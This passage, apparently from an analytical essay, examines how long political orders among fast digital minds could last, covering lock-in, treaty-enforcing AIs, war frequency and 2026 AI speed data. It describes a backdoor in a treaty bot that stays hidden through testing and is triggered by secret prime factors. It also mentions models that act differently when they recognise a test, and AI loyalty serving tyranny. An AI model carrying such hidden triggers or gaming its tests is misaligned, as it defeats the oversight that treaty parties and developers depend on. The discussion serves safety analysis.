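Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell to foreign armies after twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove most of the usual causes of such collapses. Some of the remaining causes would depend on calendar time and others on subjective time.

| What ends human orders | What it would follow among digital minds |
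|---|---|
| The ruler ages and dies | Subjective time for ems, whose minds grow inflexible with age. Vanishes for an AI that can return to a saved copy |
| A successor has other aims | The pace at which new AI models replace old ones, which depends on thinking and on building hardware. Vanishes if the same mind stays in charge |
| Values drift from one generation to the next | Subjective time, because a digital mind's values may shift as it learns. Nearly vanishes if the order keeps restoring earlier versions |
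| Soldiers and officials defect | Subjective time, because plotting is mostly thinking. Vanishes if the enforcers are reliably loyal |
| Outsiders invade | Calendar time if they need factories and armies, subjective time if they can hack their way in |
| Natural disaster | Calendar time |

Ending death from old age would probably not extend dictators' rule much by itself. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, rulers who never aged would soon lose power for other reasons.

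Natural disasters are a minor threat to fast minds. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance this century of killing off humanity or permanently ending civilisation. At that rate, one such disaster would occur on average every million calendar years, or every billion subjective years at *s* = 1,000. An AI civilisation might survive one, since it could run on nuclear power while dust blocked the sun.

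### How digital minds could keep their goals

A written constitution records only a little of what its founders thought. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma created by new technology. With AGI, a political order could store whole minds, either emulations of its founders or AIs that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares consulting these minds to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

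Stored minds must survive hardware faults, and the simplest protection is to keep several copies and, for each bit, use the value most of them agree on. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of getting a given bit wrong, the majority is wrong about three times in a million with three copies and about once in a hundred million with five.

Faults also arise while a mind is running. They build up with the number of operations, and so with subjective time, but correcting them takes little extra hardware. In the simple scheme that Finnveden and colleagues describe, the extra hardware per operation grows only with the logarithm of the total number of operations. If a mind that performs 10^15 operations per second for a year instead ran a thousand times faster for a million years, it would perform a billion times as many operations, but each would need only about 1.4 times as much hardware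 to keep the overall risk of error the same.

Majority voting works only if the copies fail independently, so the order must also spread them over many places. Voting does nothing about changes that come from correct processing. An AI has to learn to act competently, and what it learns may change its goals even if no bits are corrupted.

The remedy is to restore earlier versions of the AIs. An AI doing routine work could return to a well-tested state every subjective week, which is every ten minutes at *s* = 1,000. No AI doing that work would have more than a week of experience since its last restoration, however old the order was. In jobs that need long experience, fresher copies would supervise and test the more experienced AIs and block anything catastrophic. For a major decision, the order could run several copies of the original AI and give each the evidence in a different sequence.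 Verdicts that varied with the sequence would be a warning sign.

To prevent drift, an institution could suppress the arguments that cause it, or even halt philosophy and technology altogether. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because that is compatible with complete stagnation. They also note that restoring and testing minds in these ways would raise severe ethical problems if the minds were human, and this presumably applies to ems too.

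Loyal AIs would also enforce the treaty or constitution. A coup usually needs soldiers or officials to join in or stand aside, and an army and civil service made up of loyal AIs would do neither. The institution could also afford to have AIs watch everyone else. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about ten dollars an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expected the price to fall.

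Finnveden and colleagues regard the arguments about storage and outside threats as solid and the argument about loyalty as less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot list every possible source of drift. Their main test of loyalty is to put an AI through simulated crises. The law article *Treaty-Following AI* notes that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which is an obstacle to this approach. Finnveden and colleagues argue that testers at least as capable as the AI would know what might give the test away, and could leave the AI unsure whether the crisis was real. That works only as long as the institution does not build AIs much more capable than its testers.

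An order need not be this stable from the start. Forethought describes rulers who secure power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. The first step may be the hardest for human rulers of fast AIs, because ten calendar years at *s* = 1,000 contain 10,000 subjective years of AI politics. If upheavals follow subjective time, the rulers need extraordinary stability before they have had time to develop it.

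### Treaty bots

Treaty bots would enforce agreements between parties who may not trust each other. Bostrom and Shulman think that for many purposes a treaty bot would need to be at least as capable as a human, because it would have to use judgement. Suppose two factions agree that neither will prepare a surprise attack. A contract can hardly define every form of preparation, but a bot that understood the agreement's purpose could judge each case. It could also work at the factions' speed, which no human inspector could.

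Two parties that distrust each other could build a bot together and make it transparent enough for both to understand. This fails if one of them can plant a hidden function that the other cannot find. For parties of unequal skill, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled party design the bot and the more skilled one inspect it. The designer then has less reason to fear a trick, and the inspector is good at finding tricks. But the less skilled party may be unable to build a good enough bot.

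Finnveden and colleagues mention a kind of input that could trigger a hidden function that testing had missed. A saboteur multiplies two enormous prime numbers, puts the product into the bot and keeps the primes secret. The bot can easily check whether two numbers multiply to give the product, but the other party would find it extremely hard to work out the primes. The bot enforces the treaty in every test, then stops enforcing it when the saboteur enters the primes.

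Copying makes such a flaw more dangerous, because every copy has it and a majority vote cannot correct it. Even without planting anything, an attacker could experiment on one copy until some trick worked and then use it on all the others, which could end a peace of ten thousand subjective years in seconds.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a form of AI treaty enforcement that governments could try with agents like today's. The agents would obey their own state except where an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would find the relevant clause, consider the plausible readings, estimate the chance of a breach, and refuse if that chance was above an agreed limit. States could then rely on less intrusive inspection of each other's activities.

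Each state would still have to know that the other's agents worked this way and continued to do so. Reading an agent's reasoning may not be enough to establish this. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding. The models described the correct method for identifying those rules but had not used it to reach their answers.

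Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. A rival would have to check the known AI systems and rule out secret ones. Because AI systems help build their successors, the rival would also have to be confident that each generation would refuse to build a successor that lacked the same guarantee.

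Small risks of failure add up over many generations. If a guarantee has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each handover from one generation of AIs to the next, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred handovers. A hundred handovers would take fifty calendar years at one new generation every six months, but less than two if faster AI research produced a generation every week.

### Agreeing on a treaty in the first place

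The parties must agree to a treaty before a bot can enforce it. Bostrom and Shulman think AI is especially promising for enforcement, but are less sure how much it can help with bargaining. AI could correct some mistakes, for instance by giving military rivals a more accurate view of their own strength, but many negotiations fail because each side gains from threatening to walk away.

Suppose two factions are dividing 100 data centres, and each has bound itself never to accept fewer than 60. No division satisfies both. A treaty bot could enforce a 60–40 or 50–50 split, but it could not make the factions agree to one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes how AIs might get into this position. One might commit itself early to a high demand, hoping the other would give way. Expecting this, the other might refuse to receive any information until it could make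 its own commitment.

Thinking faster would not obviously help, because the advantage goes to whoever commits first. Factions at *s* = 1,000 might reach deadlock in minutes. More reliable commitments could make things worse, since they also make threats more practical (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*). The AIs may even bargain over the written specification of a successor that they train jointly, in which case the dispute about the treaty becomes a dispute about the successor's design.

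### Several factions instead of one ruler

The longest lifespans in *AGI and Lock-in* are for an institution with uncontested economic and military dominance. Such an institution can stop everyone else from building better AI, so it can keep its own AIs at a well-understood level. Two rival factions cannot easily do this, because each must keep improving its AIs or risk falling behind. Each therefore faces the problem of successors repeatedly. They can use the safest protection against drift, halting change altogether, only if both halt together.

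Finnveden and colleagues count an institution set up jointly by most of the world's powers as one that could become dominant. A multipolar order could therefore last if its members agreed by treaty to set up and jointly own a single enforcer.

Establishing a treaty between factions may be harder than uniting each faction internally. Bostrom and Shulman think an actor might more easily trust enforcement bots built by its own people than bots shared with a rival. They also warn that better coordination within groups can make coordination between them harder. Treaty bots might therefore make individual factions durable well before they secured a lasting peace between them.

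The balance of power may also shift after the signing. Patell and Guest point out that a penalty large enough to deter a state today may look trivial once AI has made that state much richer and stronger. The state's aims may change too, as new people take office or as power changes those already in office. The same two problems would arise between AI factions. A temporary guarantee can still be useful, because a weaker party may need it only until it catches up.

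Competition could also erode the agents' goals. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models AI agents that trade with each other and expand, and whose constitutions determine how much they care about others. Selfish agents tend to outcompete the rest. Rules against trading with them might counteract this, but the paper reports that alignment eventually collapses under both types of constitution it compares. The model is too simple to give much idea of how long the collapse would take. If agents spread by acquiring more hardware, the pace of selection would depend partly on how fast factories can produce it.

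A balance could last without any treaty if defence always took far fewer resources than attack. Forethought notes that past periods when defence had the advantage ended when somebody invented a better weapon, but suggests that the advantage might become permanent once technology stops advancing. If whole star systems were easy to defend, whoever settled them first might keep them indefinitely. Fast thinking and the passing of calendar years would do little to upset such a balance.

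### What the enforcers protect

The same methods could protect minority rights or a tyranny. With loyal AI soldiers and officials, a despot would need few human supporters. Forethought imagines Stalin copying his own mind into every seat in the Politburo and every post in the army and police. It also argues that a tyrant would have little need for surveillance if he could design citizens who never wanted to rebel.

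*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that parties could make an agreement that persists even after both regret it. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Kolt expects that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle, yet also easier for AI agents to manipulate.

One answer is to make an order resist all changes except those made in approved ways. Finnveden and colleagues give democratic voting and moral reflection as examples, and note that an institution could prevent revolutions while still letting people vote to change it. *Living constitutions* (2026) takes a related approach to the written principles that guide AI models. It proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that later revisions can draw on the views that lost. The paper tests the process in simulations but does not yet train models with it.

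Any amendment procedure also needs a timetable. If a constitution allowed one vote per calendar year, citizens at *s* = 1,000 would wait a thousand subjective years between votes. If it allowed one per subjective year, humans would have to vote about every nine hours. Treaty bots could enforce a compromise in which AIs settled their own affairs at their own speed, but no change to human property or rights took effect until ninety calendar days after its announcement. This would give humans time to object, but it would also give AIs at *s* = 1,000 about 250 subjective years to look for a way around the rule.

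## The dispute over whether faster thinking means more wars per year

Ninety calendar days of notice is a risk to humans only if AIs can fit 250 years of politics into it. The formula for a retiree's chance of escaping upheaval depends on the same assumption, that a society thinking a thousand times faster will have wars and revolutions a thousand times more often. Some people who write about AI risk doubt this and expect upheavals to continue at roughly the usual rate per calendar year, however fast the AIs think.

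The disagreement affects ordinary forecasts. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years at about ten per cent, and thinks it may be much higher in the very long run. A critic objects that fifty years is a strange unit. If AI takes off within thirty years and nobody coordinates to slow it down, the remaining twenty years could be like several thousand years of past history. Most of the long run that worries the forecaster would then fall inside the fifty years. The forecaster replies that wars did not become more frequent when economies grew faster, so calendar time may be the better measure.

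The two sides disagree less about speed than they seem to. Fitting 3,000 subjective years into twenty calendar years requires an average speed-up of 150. The sceptics guess that AIs making the most complex economic decisions will end up within a factor of 10 to 100 of human speed, and at 100 times human speed, twenty calendar years would contain 2,000 subjective years. Their disagreement is about whether the number of wars depends on how many subjective years pass.

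### Faster minds, faster growth, more decisions

AI might bring more wars per calendar year because individual minds think faster, because the economy grows faster, or because the world makes more good decisions each year. The sceptics reject all three explanations.

One thought experiment is meant to show that faster thinking need not mean more wars per year. It describes a society with as many people as ours, who think 100 times faster than we do but each make only one decision per century of calendar time. That society would presumably have fewer wars per year than ours, because in most years hardly anybody would decide anything.

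The example shows that thinking speed cannot cause a war unless somebody acts on the thoughts. But the members of its society think for 10,000 subjective years between decisions, and the example gives no reason why they would wait so long. Defenders of subjective time expect fast AIs to reach good judgements on the main issues much sooner than people do. Further thought would then add less and less, so the AIs would stop thinking and act.

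The sceptics also doubt that the minds in charge would be very fast. Designers can often trade speed for quality, and many users preferred OpenAI's GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 even though it wrote more slowly. For a job like running a company, buyers may care much more about good judgement than quick judgement. Defenders answer that this preference cannot last once the economy doubles every few weeks, because designing and building things at that pace would need much faster minds. I think they are only partly right. As with Hanson's ems, many minds at human speed can share out much of the design work, so only the steps that have to be done in sequence need a fast mind.

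The effect of economic growth on war is easier to check against history, because growth has sped up before. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, whereas the earliest doublings surely took millennia. If faster growth made wars more frequent, they should have become more frequent over the last two centuries, and the sceptics believe they did not.

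They make the same argument about decisions. There are far more people now than in 1800, so people already make many more good decisions per year. If that number determined how often wars happen, wars should have multiplied along with the population.

Defenders reply that population growth adds very few of the decisions that matter for war. A cabinet meeting takes about as long as it ever did, and a bigger country may decide more slowly because its leaders have more people to consult. Defenders would not be surprised if population and technology had made large strategic decisions several times more or less frequent, but other influences on war could easily hide a change of that size. They expect AI, by contrast, to make thinking something like a thousand times faster, while past growth never made individual people think even ten times faster.

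They also compare the effect of AI to redefining the year. If a "year" meant ten trips round the sun, wars per year and income per year would both rise tenfold. They think AI would do something close to this, along with other changes.

Faster thinking is comparable to redefining the year only if everything speeds up together. Redefining the year shortens harvests, building projects and sea voyages, measured in years, by the same factor as arguments, but faster thinking shortens only the arguments. The outcome can change when only some things speed up, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of two rival AIs.

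### How often wars have begun

In this dispute, the claim that wars did not become more frequent was at first based on a partial memory of a dataset. Statisticians have studied the question for about eighty years, and their work mostly supports the claim.

In *The Distribution of Wars in Time* (1944), the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson counted how many of 299 wars began in each year from 1500 to 1931. No war began in 223 of those 432 years, one began in 142, and two began in 48. If wars broke out at random at a constant rate, the expected figures would be about 216, 150 and 52. The upheaval formula assumes this pattern. The close match is only weak evidence against a trend, though, because a slow doubling of the rate over four centuries would hardly change those totals.

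Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested for a trend more directly in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). He used the Correlates of War list of conflicts between states that killed at least a thousand combatants. It has 95 wars from 1823 to 2003, or one every 1.9 years on average. Clauset found that a model with a constant rate of new wars and a fixed spread of sizes could produce both the violence of 1914 to 1945 and the relative calm that followed. The calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could be confident that the underlying risk had fallen.

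The world changed a great deal over the same period. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated world output and population back to 1820, and the table compares his estimates with Clauset's findings.

| If the rate of new wars had kept pace with | It would have risen between the 1820s and 2003 by a factor of about |
|---|---|
| World output | 60 |
| World population | 6 |
| The speed of economic growth | 4 |
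| Neither output, population nor growth (Clauset's constant rate) | 1 |

If the rate of war were constant, chance would rarely put more than about one and a half times as many of the ninety-five wars in one half of the period as in the other. The world had nearly three times as many people on average in the second half, and an economy about ten times as large, so a rise in proportion to either would have been detectable, but a change of twenty or thirty per cent would not.

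Other ways of counting give different answers. Mark Harrison and Nikolaus Wolf reported in *The Frequency of Wars* (2012) that conflicts between pairs of countries rose by about two per cent a year from 1870 to 2001, or about thirteenfold overall. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Steve Pickering replied in *Wars Are Becoming Less Frequent* (2014) that most of these conflicts were minor disputes, such as shows of force, and that full wars had not shown the same trend. Even the rise in disputes may have little to do with growth, because the number of sovereign states roughly quadrupled, which made about sixteen times as many pairs that could come into conflict.

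Most of those pairs could never fight, because the two countries are weak and far apart. Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist, allowed for this in *Only the Dead* (2019) by comparing the number of times states used force with the number of pairs that could realistically have done so. He found no long decline. If anything, the rate rose slowly until the end of the Cold War, then dropped sharply. He attributed much of the variation to international orders, such as the one the great powers set up after defeating Napoleon. Such orders tend to keep the peace among their members, but rival orders clash. If he is right, the number of separate orders and the relations between them affect the frequency of war more than output or population does.

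The sceptics are right about growth and population, at least within the range that history covers. If AI only made the world richer and more populous, there would be little reason to expect more frequent wars.

The record is much less useful for judging the effect of speed, because everyone in it thought at human speed, and statisticians cannot estimate the effect of something that never varied. Many other things varied, including weapons, empires and the number of democracies, and any of them could have cancelled out a modest effect of faster decisions.

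The telegraph is the nearest thing to a natural experiment. A message from London to Washington took more than a week by steamship until a working cable crossed the Atlantic in 1866 and cut the time to minutes. Clauset's constant rate of wars holds across this change, which is some evidence for the sceptics. But the telegraph only shortened the wait for messages, whereas AI would shorten the time spent reading and arguing about them. After the cable, ministers still needed as long as before to read a dispatch, argue about it and sleep on it, and armies still had to mobilise.

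War counts also miss many of the ways a political order can end. The balance between the United States and the Soviet Union ended in 1991 without a war between them, so its collapse does not appear in the Correlates of War list of interstate wars. Revolutions and expropriations do not appear either, unless they set off a war between states. Political orders could therefore break down more and more often even if the rate of interstate war stayed constant.

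### Counting decisions instead of years

Both sides could agree on a simple piece of bookkeeping. Call a decision consequential if it could end a political order: to attack, to abandon an ally, to break a treaty. Then

upheavals per calendar year = *D* × *p*

where *D* is the number of consequential decisions per calendar year and *p* is the chance that any one of them leads to an upheaval. With twenty such decisions a year and a one in 2,000 chance each time, there would be one upheaval per century on average, the rate used earlier for human-speed politics. The upheaval formula is the special case in which *D* rises in proportion to the speed-up and *p* stays the same. In the sceptics' society of fast thinkers, *s* is 100 but *D* is tiny.

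How far *D* rises depends on what happens between one decision and the next. Part of the interval goes on thinking and talking, which a speed-up shortens. The rest goes on waiting for things that thinking cannot hurry, such as a shipment, a test result or a reply from a human. If *f* is the share of the interval that people now spend waiting, decisions come faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) / *s* + *f*)

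Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster processor speeds up a job when only part of the job runs on it.

| Share of the interval spent waiting | Decisions per year at *s* = 10 | At *s* = 100 | At *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times as many | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 9 times | 50 times | 91 times |
| 10% | 5 times | 9 times | 10 times |
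| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

If waiting takes up even a tenth of the time between decisions, thinking a thousand times faster allows only about ten times as many decisions, and any further speed-up adds almost none. This is a good reason to doubt the claim that fifty years beside fast AIs would contain tens of thousands of years' worth of upheavals.

It is less comforting for the retired human. Ten times as many decisions with the same *p* would carry the same risk as *s* = 10 in the original formula, which left a 0.7 per cent chance of fifty calendar years without an upheaval. If waiting took up half the interval, the retiree would face one upheaval on average and have a 37 per cent chance of avoiding any, compared with 61 per cent beside a human-speed society. So even if the sceptics are right that most of the speed-up never reaches politics, the retiree could still face a much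 higher risk of upheaval.

The other number, *p*, may change too. A faction at *s* = 1,000 that waited ten calendar days before each decision could think about it for 27 subjective years. Better thinking might well make war less likely, for instance if both sides could predict who would win and settle on those terms without fighting. If factions used their speed to make better decisions rather than more of them, *D* would stay the same, and the order might last more calendar years than a human one.

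Competition, however, pushes AIs to decide quickly. When committing first is an advantage, as it may be in bargaining between AIs, a faction that takes ten days to think can lose to one that takes ten minutes. A treaty that set a minimum delay before certain decisions would reduce this pressure if each side could verify that the other was complying.

*D* should count only decisions made on new information or with new options. At *s* = 1,000, a faction that reconsiders a surprise attack every calendar minute has almost seventeen subjective hours to think each time. But if nothing has changed since the last minute, it will probably reach the same answer, so it does not get 1,440 separate chances a day to start a war.

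It then matters a great deal where the new options come from. Suppose two factions avoid war because each has enough missiles to survive an attack and retaliate. That balance changes when a factory delivers more missiles or somebody learns where the existing ones are, and both may take months however fast the factions think. If they instead avoid war because neither can break into the other's computers, the balance depends on a problem that can be solved mostly by thinking. The same factions, thinking at the same speed, could then lose it in an afternoon.

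## How fast AI agents run in 2026

The speed-up has so far been an assumption, usually 10, 100 or 1,000. Independent testers now time commercial AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. These timings give a rough value for *s*, but the value depends heavily on which human activity the agents are compared with.

### Tokens per second

A language model writes text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. Each token depends on those before it, so extra copies of a model cannot simply divide up one train of thought. Current models also do most of their deliberate reasoning by writing it out before they answer. Tokens written per second is therefore the best available measure of how fast a single AI mind thinks. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* calculates it by dividing the tokens written by the total time a request takes,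 including the wait for the first token.

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, writes 103 tokens a second, or about 4,600 words a minute. This counts a token as about three quarters of a word, since a million tokens fill about 1,500 A4 pages, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and a full page holds roughly 500 words.

People read, speak and write at very different speeds. The psychologist Marc Brysbaert pooled 190 studies in *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019) and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. Conversation runs at roughly 150. In 1999, Clare-Marie Karat and colleagues found that computer users composed text at a keyboard at an average of 19 words a minute.

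The table compares these rates with the output speeds of five models. The speeds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, and those for Google's two models come from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The last row is the maximum speed that the chipmaker Cerebras reports for an OpenAI model on Cerebras's specialised hardware (Er 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*).

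| Model | Tokens per second | *s* compared with composing | *s* compared with talking | *s* compared with reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 | 110 | 14 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 57 | 140 | 17 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 103 | 240 | 31 | 19 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 110 | 260 | 33 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | 750 | 1,800 | 230 | 140 |

Changing the human rate used for comparison changes *s* about twelvefold, more than switching among the first four models does. For politics, talking speed is probably the fairest comparison, since negotiation is mostly talk and silent reasoning feels to many people like talking to themselves. By that measure, the leading models run at roughly 15 to 30 times human speed. Only the fastest hardware reaches Hanson's 1,000, and only when compared with a person composing at a keyboard.

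The figure for reading is much higher. While working through the test company's tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 took in about a hundred tokens for every one it wrote. At its writing speed, that is some 10,000 tokens a second, about 2,000 times as fast as a person reads. This overstates how much new material it reads, because much of the input is its own earlier work, which the software sends back to it at every step. Still, a faction of such agents could read a rival's entire correspondence in minutes and then take hours to agree on a response.

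All of these figures assume that a model and a person need the same number of words to do the same thinking, which is probably false. Fable 5.2 spends an average of 44 minutes on each of the test company's tasks and writes about 200,000 words in that time, more than most novels contain. No accountant or programmer writes that much to finish one assignment. If a professional would need an eight-hour day for the same task, the model is only 11 times as fast, or 55 times if the professional would need a forty-hour week. Artificial Analysis calculates the 44 minutes by dividing tokens by speed, which leaves out time spent waiting for other software to run, so the real speed-up would be lower.

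### Whether better models have slowed down

Those who doubt that AI would bring more wars per year expected better models to drift towards human speed, as GPT-4 seemed to do.

Writing speeds in 2026 show no such drift. Gemini 4 Neon scores a point higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on a combined index of difficult tests and writes almost twice as fast. Er says the Cerebras service is eleven times faster than Claude Fable 5, which puts Fable 5 at about 68 tokens a second and makes Fable 5.2 about one and a half times as fast as Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra is an exception, since it wrote more slowly than any of these. But Er says developers have always had to choose between speed and intelligence, because larger models need more computation per token, and better hardware has so far offset much of that extra computation.

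Delay has also grown because models can spend longer thinking before they answer. Users can set how long GPT-6 Astra thinks. At its lowest setting it takes about 3 minutes per task and scores 43 on the index, and at its highest it takes 19 minutes and scores 57. It writes at nearly the same speed at both settings, 49 and 45 tokens a second. Fable 5.2 has the highest score of any model, 65, and is among the slowest, taking more than three times as long per task as the typical model in its class.

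So the sceptics were right that people will wait for a better answer, but models produce it by thinking for longer at the same speed. In the terms used earlier, *s* stays the same while the number of decisions per calendar year falls, because each decision takes more subjective time. This delay may also shrink. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists it at 14 minutes per task.

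The sceptics' other guess, a speed-up of 10 to 100, fits the leading models well when compared with human speech, but it fits the fast services badly. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, describes a version of GPT-6 Astra that writes up to eight times faster than the standard one. At that speed it would write about 360 tokens a second, or about 110 times as fast as a person talks. Harris, who writes for the chipmaker NVIDIA, says the extra speed helps most when an agent repeatedly writes code, runs a tool, checks the result and decides what to do next.

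The tool does not run any faster, though. If an agent spends eight seconds writing and two seconds waiting for a test to finish, writing eight times as fast cuts the loop from ten seconds to three, so the agent finishes work a little over three times as fast.

### Years of labour without years of experience

The AI projects that seem to fit centuries of thought into days do so more by running many agents at once than by running each one faster. Andrew Wiles completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, but nobody had translated all of it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes a mathematician with a five-year grant to do this. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents did it in eleven days. Anthropic had expected the work to take years. It reports that the agents proved 30,300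 theorems along the way and wrote 13 million lines of Lean.

If there were fifty agents, their eleven days of work would total 550 agent-days, or a year and a half. That is 45 subjective years of labour at *s* = 30 and about 360 at *s* = 240, the figure for composing text. But each agent worked for only eleven calendar days, which is eleven subjective months at *s* = 30 and a little over seven subjective years at *s* = 240.

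Even eleven months is too high. Fable 5.2 can hold a million tokens in its working memory. At a hundred tokens a second, an agent would write that many in under three hours, and it would fill its memory sooner if it also had to read. An agent that wrote without a break for eleven days would fill its working memory 95 times, and each time it would have to continue from whatever notes or summaries it had kept.

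Dividing the work this way succeeds only if the pieces do not have to wait for each other. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, built Prove2Me, the platform the agents used. It holds all the statements in a single tree and tracks which theorem depends on which. Lean lets an author leave a placeholder where a proof is missing, so an agent could use a theorem that another agent had stated but not yet proved, as long as somebody eventually proved it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that no placeholders remained in the final version.

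Without such a device, the longest chain of dependent steps would set a minimum time. With fifty agents, each theorem took about 26 agent-minutes on average. At that rate, a chain of a hundred theorems, each of which had to wait for the one before, would take at least 43 hours, however many agents were working.

The classification of finite simple groups is a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days. If there were fifty agents and *s* is again 30, they did about a century of labour in total, or about two subjective years each.

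Both proofs existed before the agents started. The mathematician with the grant told The Next Web that we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat result, only about what formalisation can now do. Having a known proof makes it much easier to divide the work among agents. An AI faction could divide some of its political work in the same way, such as reading intercepted messages, drafting plans for every move a rival might make or searching a treaty for loopholes. Fifty agents might do a century of such work in a month.

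Bargaining is harder to split up, because each offer depends on the reply to the last one. If each side takes five minutes to consider an offer, a hundred rounds of offer and reply take nearly 17 hours, and a larger delegation helps only if it makes each reply quicker. It is also hard to speed up finding out whether an ally stays loyal when loyalty is against its interests, because a faction has to wait for the temptation to arise. An order that has been through 250 agent-years of work in a week may therefore have survived very few real tests.

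### What politics needs from a mind that lasts

A political order among people depends on individuals who remember what others did to them, care about their reputations, and are still around when a promise comes due. Current AI agents have some of these traits, mostly supplied by systems outside the model.

An agent's memory beyond its working limit consists of files. An agent takes three hours to fill a million tokens, which is about three and a half subjective days at the speed of human speech. Anything it knows about events a subjective week ago therefore comes from what it or its operator wrote down. These records can be more accurate than a diplomat's memory, but they are easier to tamper with, since whoever controls the files can delete or invent the record of a grudge.

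Reputation works unusually among AIs because all copies of a model share the same training. A faction that deals with one copy learns something about the others, much as it would with members of one of Hanson's clans. A model could show in a day that a thousand of its copies kept a thousand small promises. That would be good evidence of how it behaves when little is at stake, but it wouldn't tell others much about what the model would do if betrayal could win it everything.

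Developers also replace models quickly. Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth release in seven weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its successor about eleven weeks later. At *s* = 30, eleven weeks is a little over six subjective years. The successor can read about a promise in its predecessor's files, but its training may give it different reasons for keeping that promise. A partner who wants to know whether an agreement still holds therefore needs to watch the release schedule as well as the agent's conduct. An agent running on a model with downloadable weights could avoid being replaced this way, because nobody could force its operator to upgrade.

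### Simulated societies

Researchers have put agents together in artificial worlds to see what kind of society they form. These experiments involve three kinds of time that are easy to confuse: calendar time, the agents' subjective time and simulated time.

In Smallville, a 2023 simulation by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, 25 agents lived in a small virtual town. The software stored each agent's memories and retrieved those that were recent, important or relevant to the current situation. One agent decided to run for mayor, and after two simulated days eight of the 25 knew about it. Those two days took several calendar days to compute, so this society ran more slowly than a human one.

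Project Sid, a 2024 experiment by the company Altera, placed agents in the video game *Minecraft*. In one test, the agents voted on changes to a tax law after other agents had campaigned for or against it, and then adjusted how much they paid. A run lasted four calendar hours, or twelve days in the game. The game's clock ran 72 times faster than the calendar only because a *Minecraft* day lasts twenty minutes. At *s* = 30, the agents would have had at most five subjective days of thought.

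*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) studies elections among agents that share a resource they can exhaust, such as a fishing lake. Candidates propose policies, and the one with the most votes sets the group's agenda. The experiment compares these groups with groups that have a fixed leader or no leader. Leaders who aimed to maximise the whole group's reward tended to be more cooperative. The setting builds on an earlier simulation, GovSim, in which a full run covers twelve monthly rounds. That is long enough to see whether a group destroys its lake, but too short to observe dynasties, constitutional crises or later generations that no longer know why the rules exist.

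The experiment closest to a political order is *Emergence World* (2026), which ran continuously for fifteen calendar days. Its agents reason in ordinary language, write to each other freely and choose among a large set of tools. Their governing procedures can change the world irreversibly, so a bad collective decision stays in force. The platform can also fill one world with copies of a single model and another with models from rival companies, to test how much an agent's conduct depends on its neighbours. This comparison is the most useful one for studying AI factions, because identical copies may agree for reasons that would not apply to different models.

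Fifteen days at *s* = 30 is fifteen subjective months, and at *s* = 240 it is about ten subjective years. Both figures are upper limits, since agents in a shared world spend part of their time waiting for each other. An experiment at *s* = 30 would have to run for about eighteen months to give its agents as much thinking time as the diplomats who managed the Cold War had. At OpenAI's recent pace, developers would release seven successors to the agents' model in that time.

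## Two rival AIs in the AI 2027 scenario

Nobody has run AI agents long enough to watch a balance of power form and break up, so any dates and speeds have to come from forecasts. One of the most detailed is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. They meant it as a prediction and tested their ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises, but they admit that predicting what AIs smarter than people would do is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

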